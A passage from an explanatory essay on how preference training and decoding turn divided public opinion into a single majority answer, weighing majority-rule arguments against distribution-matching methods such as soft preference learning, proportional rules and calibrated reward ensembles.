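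At $\beta = 1$, the Llama version with the lowest divergence was less fluent than ordinary RLHF, with a perplexity of 5.64 compared with 4.82, and its replies were more than twice as long. Its entropy was also lower, even though the method adds an entropy term. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on replies to which the reference model already assigns high probability.

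### Later remedies

The 2024 experiments used small models, and later work has kept the diagnosis while changing the repair. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms. A cross-entropy term keeps the model close to text that the reference model finds likely, and an entropy term keeps its probability spread out. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy term its own weight $\alpha$, so that the odds become

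$$\frac{\pi(\text{no})}{\pi(\text{yes})} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{no})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{yes})}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves the population's odds unchanged, and $\beta = 0.1$ gives the reference model little influence. If the reference model answers "no" 30% of the time, the resulting model would now do so 53% of the time, close to the population's 55%.

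When Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, another open model, this way, they got the best results from values of $\alpha$ between the usual setting and full proportionality. Above that range, the replies got worse. One reason may be that labelers disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably random error, which overweighting the majority helps to filter out. A developer who wants to preserve real disagreement needs more than vote counts to tell it apart from carelessness.

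GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that successfully optimizing this objective produces collapse, whichever algorithm is used. They add that two replies with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so lowering $\beta$ never makes a rare reply more likely relative to an equally good common one. Their remedy raises the rewards of good but rare replies until all good replies have the same target probability. In their tests, it increased diversity without reducing quality. However, this is the wrong target for a divided public, because if both answers on the voting age count as good, the remedy aims for a 50:50 split between them, whatever the vote was.

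*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. Rare answers then get a larger reward each time they appear, and training settles where the model's probabilities are proportional to the rewards. If the developer uses the vote shares as rewards, the majority answer's probability $q$ satisfies $0.55/q = 0.45/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.55$. Bradley–Terry scores would have to be converted first, because only their differences are meaningful, not their ratios.

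*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training the model to reduce the squared difference between the spread of its sampled answers and a target spread computed from the rewards. The method was designed for reasoning problems, where variety helps a model find a correct solution, and it may or may not reproduce the proportions of a split in public opinion.

### Decoding

With greedy decoding, a model that has perfectly learned a 55:45 split in favor of "no" will still answer "no" every time. An evaluation that reads the model's probabilities directly would not detect this.

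Greedy decoding also magnifies small errors. Suppose a model's estimates for 55:45 questions are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. On about 16% of those questions, its estimate for the majority's answer falls below 50%, and greedy decoding gives the minority's answer every time. With sampling from the same estimates, the share of each answer would usually be off by only a few points.

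In free text, the most likely first token may not belong to the most likely position. Asked about a proposed change, a model might open with "Yes" 45% of the time, "No" 30% of the time, and "Keep" (as in "Keep it at 18") 25% of the time. "No" and "Keep" both oppose the change, so the model opposes it in 55% of its replies, but greedy decoding starts with "Yes". A test that offers only the letters A and B would miss this problem, because each position has just one token.

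Other common settings remove minority answers that fall below a threshold. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. At $p = 0.9$, a setting that Slocum and colleagues tested, it keeps both answers when the split is 55:45 or even 88:12. Once reward training at $\beta = 0.05$ has moved the split to 98:2, the same setting removes "yes" completely.

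Mazeika and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 for most of their preference measurements, usually asking each question ten times. They report that changing the temperature hardly affected the average utilities of two GPT-4o models, with correlations above 0.99. This suggests that temperature has little effect on the ranking of outcomes, but it is weak evidence about the proportions of answers, because a correlation stays the same when every gap between utilities grows by the same factor.

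Sampling at a temperature of 1 corrects only the distortion from decoding. Turning 88:12 back into 55:45 would take a temperature of 10. That might work for a single-letter answer, but the software applies the temperature to every token, and long replies become incoherent at much lower temperatures. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a story sampled at 1.4 broke down into fragments of code and non-words. Soft preference learning avoids much of this damage by adjusting the probabilities of whole replies during training, which leaves their ranking intact.

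### Which repair fixes what

These effects build on one another. Suppose a developer labels each comparison with the majority vote of seven voters, trains on the resulting rewards at $\beta = 0.1$ with a reference model that favors neither answer, and deploys the trained model with greedy decoding. The table shows how the probability of "no" changes on questions that split 55:45, assuming each repair works perfectly.

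| Repairs | In the labels | After reward training | In the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| Train on every vote | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| Match preferences in reward training | 61% | 61% | 100% |
| Sample at temperature 1 | 61% | 99% | 99% |
| Train on every vote and match preferences | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| All three | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Soft labels belong in the same row as training on every vote, because both address the counting of votes. Preference-matching regularization, soft preference learning with $\alpha = 1$ and rewards divided by probability all address reward maximization. The six-citizen assembly avoided both problems in training, since it used vote shares as targets and no reward. Greedy decoding would still have made its retrained model give the same answer each time it was asked a given question.

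## The case for training toward the majority position

Turning a 55:45 split into a firm "no" is a fault only if the developer wanted the model to reproduce the split. People usually vote to reach a decision, and few would divide a term of office between two candidates in proportion to a 55:45 result. Defenders of the majority-position target can use the standard arguments for majority rule, but these depend on assumptions that a panel of simulated citizens may not meet.

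### Fairness between two answers

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Every possible combination of votes leads to a result, which is a win for one option or a tie.
- Only the number of votes matters, not who cast them (anonymity).
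- If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
- If an option is tied or ahead and one more voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

A panel of six is enough to illustrate the short proof. Anonymity means that only the count matters. If the vote is 3–3 and everyone switches sides, the count is still 3–3, so the result can't change. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie, the only result that is its own reverse. If one voter then moves to "no", positive responsiveness makes "no" the winner at 4–2, and further moves to "no" can't undo the win. The same steps work for "yes".

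Any other rule breaks at least one condition. *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives the examples of counting one person's vote twice, which breaks anonymity, and requiring two-thirds support for one option, which breaks neutrality. There can be good reasons to break neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions the presumption of innocence, and a developer might likewise want strong support before a model recommends changing the voting age. But on this argument, a developer with no reason to favor any citizen or either answer should go with the majority.

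May's theorem only compares rules that return a verdict. A 55:45 target is not a verdict, so the theorem doesn't show that it is worse than the majority-position target. A model that samples from the vote shares also treats citizens alike and answers alike, and each extra vote for "no" makes the model more likely to answer "no". A developer can therefore use the theorem to choose a verdict when the model has to give one, but the theorem doesn't establish that it has to.

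With more than two options, May's theorem no longer identifies a single rule. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that plurality voting and ranked points also satisfy May's conditions. Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

Simulated panels raise a further problem, because anonymity is valuable for the sake of the people who vote, and a simulated citizen gains nothing from equal treatment. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should not automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or replace fair and transparent ways of making decisions. A developer who counts six simulated votes equally treats actual citizens fairly only if those votes accurately represent theirs.

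### Agreement

Suppose a citizen chosen at random asks the model about the voting age. If a share $p$ of citizens would say "no" and the model says "no" with probability $q$, the chance that they agree is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

This expression is linear in $q$, so it is highest at $q = 1$ whenever $p$ is above one half. Reward maximization pushes a model to certainty for the same reason, and a developer who wants the model to agree with as many people as possible should want that result.

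| Split | Always give the majority's answer | Sample from the distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 55% | 50.5% | 4.5 points |
| 75:25 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80:20 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 95:5 | 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 points |

Training toward the majority position has the largest advantage over sampling when opinion splits 75:25. On closer questions it gains less agreement, and on more lopsided ones sampling already gives the majority's answer most of the time.

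Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved a related result due to the political scientist Douglas Rae. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each voter gets a utility of 1 if the decision matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't. If everyone is equally likely beforehand to prefer either option, majority rule gives each person the highest expected utility. People who didn't yet know what the questions would be, or which side they would take, would therefore all have reason to choose it.

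In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) also allow voters to be unsure how much they will care, and compare rules that treat voters alike and never reward them for misreporting their preferences. Majority rule is the best of these in many settings, but when voters' preferences are correlated, another rule is sometimes better for everyone.

The averages also don't show who gains and who loses. When the model samples from a 55:45 distribution, it agrees with a "no" supporter 55% of the time and with a "yes" supporter 45% of the time. Always giving the majority's answer raises the first figure to 100% and lowers the second to zero. Average agreement rises by 4.5 points because 55% of citizens gain 45 points and the rest lose 45. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each side cares and whether the same people lose on the next question.

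### Accuracy

Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether lowering the voting age would raise turnout. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed why a majority can be trusted on such questions. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one voter's errors don't make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

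The calculation is the same as for the labels of random panels, so if each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of a panel of 1,001 is almost always right. Turning a small lead into near certainty was an error when the aim was to represent opinion, but it is what the developer wants on a factual question. A model that kept the 55:45 split would give the wrong answer 45% of the time, even though the votes had made the right answer almost certain.

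I think this is the best argument for the majority-position target, but it applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the vote. If there is no fact about whether 16-year-olds should vote, a larger panel can only establish which side has more supporters. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers can still use the theorem, but must show that people tend to get them right.

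The Condorcet jury theorem works in reverse when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of a 1,001-person panel will almost always pick the wrong answer. Masley points out in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that a model built to represent the median American would be unsure about evolution.

Simulated citizens that all run on one model also fail the independence condition, because they share its errors whatever profiles they are given. Suppose these shared errors leave each citizen with a 70% chance of being right on 62.5% of questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Each citizen is still right 55% of the time overall, but a panel of 1,001 is right on only about 62.5% of questions, because its majority is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second. Adding more citizens would not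 help. Real voters have a milder version of this problem, since they often rely on the same misleading evidence. When they do, their majority's accuracy also levels off below 100%.

### Predictability

Two people who ask a sampling model the voting-age question will get opposite answers 49.5% of the time. This looks arbitrary to users and makes the model hard to test. A tester who sees a single "yes" can't tell whether the model is broken. Confirming from replies alone that it says "no" 55% of the time, to within 3 points, takes about 1,000 replies to that one question.

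A model with a fixed answer is much easier to check. The developer can publish a list of questions with the answer the model should give to each, and anyone who gets a different answer has found a fault. Regulators and journalists can check the answers without access to the model's probabilities.

However, this argument supports any fixed answer, not just the majority's. A model that always said "yes" would be just as predictable, and so would one that always replied that 55% of citizens oppose the change. The majority's answer can also change between versions of a model. If the public is split 51:49, about a quarter of random polls of 1,000 people will show the minority ahead. A developer who ran a new poll before each retraining could therefore reverse the model's answer even though nobody had changed their mind.

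### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 55 citizens mildly prefer to keep the voting age at 18 and 45 strongly prefer to lower it. If getting their way is worth 1 unit to each of the 55 and 3 units to each of the 45, the majority's answer produces 55 units of benefit, while the minority's would have produced 135. *Voting Squared* (2015) has a similar example about a park that would greatly benefit a large minority of elderly people and young families, while a bare majority has no strong feelings about it.

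Rae and Taylor's result assumes that every voter gets the same utility from winning. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) drop that assumption and propose weighting each person's vote by their stake in the decision. The weighted vote here is 135 to 55 for "yes". If each weight equals the difference the decision makes to that person's interests, the option with the most weighted votes also has the greatest total benefit. They accept equal votes where stakes are roughly equal, which they think is a reasonable assumption for major elections.

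Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by people's interests, so feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to get a bigger say. This prevents an obvious abuse, but the developer still has to judge whose interests a question affects. For example, 16-year-olds have an unusually large stake in the voting age, but a poll of current voters would leave them out.

The same objection applies to distributional targets. A 55:45 target also counts every citizen once, so a developer worried about intensity has to collect data on how strongly people hold their views, whichever target they choose.

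Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove how much satisfaction a training method can lose by relying on pairwise votes. In their model, each user gets a satisfaction $u$ between 0 and 1 from each possible reply. The Bradley–Terry formula now applies to each user separately, so a user chooses reply $x$ over reply $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

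The number $s$ measures how reliably people vote for what they prefer. Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it is not the strength of the KL penalty. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction that any permitted model could achieve to the average satisfaction that the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the available satisfaction.

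In this model, votes carry some information about intensity, because people with mild preferences vote against them more often than people with strong ones. Suppose someone choosing between the best and worst possible replies picks the worst 1% of the time, which makes $s$ about 4.6. Suppose also that the two answers differ in satisfaction by 1 for the 45 strong supporters of "yes" and by one third for the 55 mild supporters of "no". The strong supporters vote for their preferred answer 99% of the time and the mild supporters only 82%, so "no" gets about 46% of the votes and loses. The majority answer is now "yes", which is also the answer that does the most good.

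That correction is only partial. Suppose 18% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from reply A and 0 from reply B, while the other 82% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. The second group votes for B 61% of the time, but B still wins with 50.4% of the vote. B gives users an average satisfaction of 0.082, while A would give them 0.18.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user provides one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

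$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}},$$

which is about 2.34 at $s = 4.6$. Even unlimited votes don't help, because different populations can produce exactly the same pattern of votes. For a question with only two answers, their argument also implies that the majority's answer never does worse than this.

Standard RLHF can do worse when there are more replies to choose from. Without a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, its worst-case distortion is at least roughly $s$ when $s$ is large, about twice the minimum. It is at most the square of the formula above (about 5.5 at $s = 4.6$). With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

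The exponential case involves three replies. Labelers mostly compare A and B with a popular reply C, which the reference model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between A and B, and it scores B above A because a tiny minority loves B. The limit keeps the trained model from producing C often, so it produces B instead, although A would satisfy far more people. The example depends on a large mismatch between the replies labelers compare and the replies the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They also show that the distortion can be unbounded if the pairs labelers see are not drawn independently.

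An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the minimum. It looks for a model whose replies would win at least half the votes against those of any other permitted model. Part of the loss from standard methods therefore comes from compressing everyone's votes into one reward score, and a developer can avoid that part without asking people how much they care.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues didn't measure how much satisfaction real users lose. Their bounds also rely on people with mild preferences voting inconsistently. If people with mild views are settled in them, they will give the same answer every time, so the vote will stay 55:45 and won't reflect that the minority has more at stake.

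### Losing every time

Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average satisfaction is not enough to make a model fair to a divided public. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 questions that each split 55:45. If the same 55% of citizens form the majority every time, the model agrees with them on all 100 questions and with the other 45% on none. If an unrelated 55% form the majority on each question, nearly everyone agrees with the model on 45 to 65 questions.

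The vote counts and the average agreement of 55% are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to count wins by person instead of by question, which means asking the same people many questions. The simulated assembly drew a new panel for each question, so it couldn't be used to follow individual citizens.

Rae and Taylor's argument fails for a permanent minority. It depends on each person being equally likely to take either side, but a member of the 45% bloc can predict before each vote that the answer will go against them.

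John Stuart Mill discussed this problem in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). The civil-liberties lawyer Arthur Eisenberg writes that Mill looked to electoral systems that would represent minorities more equally. One is cumulative voting, which lets each voter put several votes on a single candidate, so a minority that concentrates its votes can win a seat. Lani Guinier, a legal scholar and voting-rights litigator, returned to the subject in *The Tyranny of the Majority*. According to *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier*, she wanted to keep majority rule but protect people with minority viewpoints from its excesses.

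A legislature elected in proportion to opinion might still vote 55 to 45 against lowering the voting age, but 45 of its members would have argued for the change. A model that always answers "no" matches the legislature's decision but omits the minority's arguments. Mill's and Guinier's proposals address representation as well as the final vote, so a defender of majority rule can accept them and still object to a model that never gives the minority's view.

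A defender can reply that losing does not always leave a grievance. *A Place at the Table, or the Whole Damn Dining Room?* (2018) gives the example of American men's colleges that began admitting women between 1955 and 1975. Many alumni and some faculty objected, but nearly all of the opposition disappeared once the predicted harms failed to appear. The essay treats disagreement as a concern only when it persists and affects how the factions deal with each other in general. It's less clear how a model's answer could win over the losing side this way, since it doesn't put a policy into practice and let people see the results.

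Masley objects to making models represent majority opinion because he thinks it pushes everyone towards one set of values. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim voting on whether to build a mosque. The mosque would probably lose, although it matters far more to the Muslims than to anyone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would weight each vote by the voter's stake in the outcome. If all the Catholics voted against the mosque and the remaining 10% abstained, the Muslims would then win as long as each had more than eight times as much at stake as each Catholic.

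The town's vote would stop people from building, whereas a user who disagrees with a chatbot's opinion on the voting age can ignore it. The objection is much stronger against a model that decides the town's planning applications.

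## The case for matching the distribution of opinion

When citizens split 55–45 on a question, a model with a distributional target gives the minority's answer in 45% of its replies. Even a group that is in the minority on every such question therefore sometimes gets its answer. Average agreement is 4.5 points lower than if the model always gave the majority's answer. Defenders of the distributional target also argue that the split itself is worth learning.

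### Disagreement as information

Wu and Bodhwani give a formula for distributional pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues defined it:

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $g$ the reference population. $P_M$ is the model's probability and $P_H$ is the share of people who give that answer, which a survey can only estimate.

Under this definition, a model's answers should vary as much as the population's opinions do, and no more. A model that splits its answers evenly on a question where 95% of citizens agree fails, as does one that always answers "no" on the voting age. A wide spread of answers may also come from the model's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among citizens.

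Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF fits the model to an average preference and so treats the differences between people as noise. That is reasonable if the 1,000 votes are imperfect readings of one correct answer, as in Condorcet's theorem, but not if 450 citizens want something different from the other 550, because a more careful poll would find the same 450. Asking people twice helps to tell the cases apart, since a careless labeler will often switch answers and someone with a settled view will usually give the same one.

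The proportions of people holding each opinion matter most to those who want to know about the public. A researcher piloting a survey or simulating a population learns little from a model that returns only the most common answer.

An ordinary user benefits less from a distributional target, since each reply is a single random draw. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is unwanted when a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour. But a developer can train for the distribution without giving users random answers. The software could read the model's probabilities and tell the user that about 55% of citizens oppose the change. Asking the model to state the percentage itself is riskier. Wu and Bodhwani warn that token probabilities, sampled answers and self-reported percentages are different quantities. Training one of them to match a survey doesn't guarantee that the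 others will match it.

### Measuring the gap

A developer needs a number for how far the model is from the population. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

With two answers, this is simply the difference in percentage points. Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with their midpoint, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

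$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M).$$

Many papers report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. The table compares four models with a population that splits 55:45.

| Model's probability of "no" | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | KL divergence, in nats |
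|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | infinite |

The KL divergence from the population to the model is infinite when the model assigns zero probability to an answer that some people give, so one such question would make the average over thousands of questions infinite. The Jensen–Shannon distance stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which gives nonzero probability to every answer that either distribution does.

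A model can score a small total variation distance and still leave out a minority's answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, respondents choose three answers in the proportions 70:20:10 and the model predicts 70:30:0. The distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A model that predicted 60:30:10 would have the same distance and still give all three answers. The Jensen–Shannon distance does distinguish the two models, at 0.24 for the one that drops the answer and 0.10 for the one that keeps it.

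The survey has sampling error too. If only 50 people from a subgroup answer a question that splits 55:45, a perfect model will appear almost 6 points off on average, so a 3-point difference between two models means very little.

### Training on known shares

The simplest case is a question for which a survey already supplies the target. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, have the model produce each reply in two steps. It first generates a label for a belief, such as "somewhat bad job", and then writes text that expresses the belief. The probability of a reply $y$ is

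$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\, p(y \mid b, x),$$

where $b$ runs over the possible beliefs. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, has a loss for each factor. A calibration loss moves the probabilities of the belief labels towards the survey shares. A preference loss then applies direct preference optimization within each belief. Given the belief "no", the model learns to prefer text that argues for "no"; given "yes", it learns the reverse. The two sides' preferences no longer compete, because each applies only under its own belief.

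Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn opinion-survey questions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa into short dialogues, with a reply for each possible answer. They trained small open models separately for each country. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the answers of the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, and the country's survey answers.

| Country | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Group Distributional Preference Optimization |
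|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

On a question that splits 55:45, a distance of 0.352 corresponds to a model that gives the majority's answer 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the base of the logarithm. A distance of 0.068 corresponds to an error of 8 to 10 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning came fairly close to the survey proportions because the training examples contained each belief in those proportions. Direct preference optimization then undid much of this. When Yao and colleagues tried the two losses separately, the calibration loss closed most of the gap, but the preference loss did not.

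These distances describe the belief labels, but users read the text that follows them. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the new method's replies on Pythia-2.8B expressed their stated belief, compared with 44% to 47% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the label is "no" 55% of the time and four replies in ten don't express their label, nobody can infer how often users would read an argument for "no".

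The method also needs data that include each person's belief, and a new model for each population. When the beliefs are missing, Yao and colleagues suggest using software that detects a text's stance.

### Inferring shares from comparisons

Most preference data come without a survey. Labelers compare two replies at a time, and the dataset often doesn't record who they are or what they would have chosen from the full list of replies. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out how much of the distribution of opinion a developer can recover from comparisons alone.

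With two answers, the comparisons reveal everything, because the vote between them is the distribution. With three, they may not. Consider two populations that rank answers A, B and C:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, then A, then C | 1/3 | none |
| C, then A, then B | 1/3 | none |
| C, then B, then A | none | 1/3 |

Two populations can each prefer answer A to B, A to C and B to C by two to one, even though a third of the first population ranks B first and nobody in the second does. A method that uses only pairwise comparisons therefore cannot match each answer's share of first choices in both populations.

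Comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose first choice is B will vote for B against any other answer, so B's share of first choices can't exceed its worst result in any comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u$ and give each answer a probability in proportion to it:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example, the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, which gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. These don't exactly match the distribution of first choices in either population, but in both, each answer's probability is at least three quarters of its share of first choices. On the voting-age question, the limits are 0.55 and 0.45, and the rule returns exactly 55% and 45%.

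Kim and colleagues prove that their rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- If some people move an answer up their rankings, its probability doesn't fall (monotonicity).
- If everyone ranks one answer above another, the model gives it at least as much probability (Pareto efficiency).
- Every answer gets at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the share of people who rank it first, where $\alpha$ is above zero and depends on the population (population-proportional alignment).
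- A group that lies about its rankings can't raise its favourite answer above a limit that depends on the group's size (population-bounded manipulability).

An $\alpha$ of 1 would mean exact proportionality. The rule guarantees an $\alpha$ of at least $1/\sum_j u_j$, which a developer can calculate from the comparisons. With $M$ answers, no method can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population. If every comparison ties, one answer could be the first choice of half the population and the last choice of the other half, and a developer could not tell this from the data.

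RLHF without a KL penalty and Nash learning from human feedback both fail the last two axioms, because both always give the majority's answer to a question on which opinion splits 55:45. Nash learning fails them despite its guarantee on average satisfaction.

In an example of manipulation from the proofs, 30% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. RLHF without a penalty always gives A, which has the best average rank. If B's supporters pretend to prefer C to A, A's average falls and the model always gives B. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises B only from 36% to 45%, which is the true share of B's supporters.

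The axiom counts only first choices, so if someone's favourite answer is rare, it ignores their second choice, even one that most people could accept. Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

### A dial between the two targets

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both always choose the Condorcet winner and be proportional. On the voting-age question, "no" is the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always chooses it gives no representation to the 45% who disagree.

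Their compromise adds a sharpness setting $\kappa$ (they call it $\beta$, but it isn't the strength of the KL penalty):

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i\, e^{\kappa u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\, e^{\kappa u_j}}.$$

The model answers "no" 55% of the time at $\kappa = 0$, 77% at $\kappa = 10$ and 96% at $\kappa = 30$. As $\kappa$ grows further, the model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. Reward training with a weak KL penalty also sharpens the distribution of opinion, but as a side effect of a setting that developers choose for other reasons. When setting $\kappa$, the developer has to deliberately choose a point between proportionality and majority rule.

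Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They scored each method by its $\alpha$ and by how often people preferred its recommendation to a random film. The proportional rule had an $\alpha$ of 0.49 and won 60% of comparisons. RLHF won 78%, but it left out at least one film that had supporters, so its $\alpha$ was zero. Raising $\kappa$ moved the rule smoothly from the first result to the second.

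A language model can't compare a reply with every possible rival, so training takes two steps. A selector model learns to find the rival that most often beats a given reply, and the reply's share of the vote against that rival gives an estimate of $u$. The language model then learns to match the probabilities the formula assigns, with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 artificial evaluators ranked ten colours. In the other two, evaluators split 80% to 20%, between simple and expert replies in one task and between friendly and unfriendly replies in the other. The win rate is how often evaluators would prefer the trained model's reply to the original model's.

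| Task | $\alpha$, proportional rule | $\alpha$, direct preference optimization | Win rate, proportional rule | Win rate, direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62% | 86% |
| Expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

In theory, $\alpha$ should be 1 when there are only two answers, so 0.14 and 0.50 are disappointing. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the replies by group, and they attribute the weak effect of $\kappa$ on these two tasks to sorting errors. The colour task avoids that problem because they read the model's probabilities directly, yet the worst-served colour still got only about a tenth of its proportional share. They present the experiments as initial evidence that the method scales, which seems right, since the theory is much better developed than the experiments.

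### Many reward functions instead of one

Preference-matching regularization keeps a single reward model and changes what the language model optimises. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual optimisation but replaces the single reward model with a weighted ensemble of reward functions, each of which ranks replies in its own consistent way.

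The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weight of the functions that prefer one reply equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the voting age, 11 out of 20 equally weighted functions would score "no" higher. Exact calibration is too much to ask, so Halpern and colleagues allow an average squared error of $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{p}(x, y_1, y_2) - p^*(x, y_1, y_2)\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon.$$

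Here $\hat{p}$ is the ensemble's split on a pair of replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, and $p^*$ is the annotators' split.

A developer would then train one language model on each reward function and, for each request, pick one of the models at random according to the weights. This makes good use of preference collapse, because each model can give the same answer to a question every time while the random choice between models preserves the disagreement. If 55% of the weight belongs to models that always answer "no", users get "no" 55% of the time.

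This would be impractical if the ensemble needed a function for every annotator. Halpern and colleagues prove that some ensemble of about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions is always enough to keep the average squared error within $\varepsilon$, however many people or questions there are. They draw $k$ annotators at random and give each an equally weighted function that matches their preferences. On a pair where a share $p$ of the population prefers the first reply, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one draw must do at least as well as the average, so an ensemble this accurate exists. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough, and for 5 points, 100 are. With six functions, the typical error could be about 20 points, the same as the standard error of the six-citizen panels.

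The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but developers can't use it to find one because they never see an annotator's complete preferences. Even for a single prompt with a finite list of replies and exactly known vote shares, no algorithm can find a perfect one in a reasonable time as the list grows, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, train the next on the errors that remain, and then adjust all the weights. They repeat this until they have eight reward models.

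Tests of the procedure used Llama-3-8B and four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from other models. The baseline was an ideal reward function that always sides with the majority. Its squared error is 0.2025 on a question that splits opinion 55:45. Ensembles of two to four reward functions beat this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six functions.

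That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. Two functions with opposite preferences and equal weights would predict 50:50 on every question and beat the ideal majority function wherever the majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in one dataset and 74% to 84% in the others. The steady improvement up to six functions suggests that the ensembles learned more than to predict an even split. A harder test would compare them with the Bradley–Terry probabilities from a single ordinary reward model.

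Small annotator groups also make the measurement less precise. With four annotators per question, as in one of the datasets, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would still show a squared error of about 0.06 on a 55:45 question, because four votes give only a rough estimate of the true split. Pairwise calibration also has the same limitation as the proportional rule, since an ensemble can match every comparison between A, B and C and still be wrong about how many people like B best.

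### Harmful views

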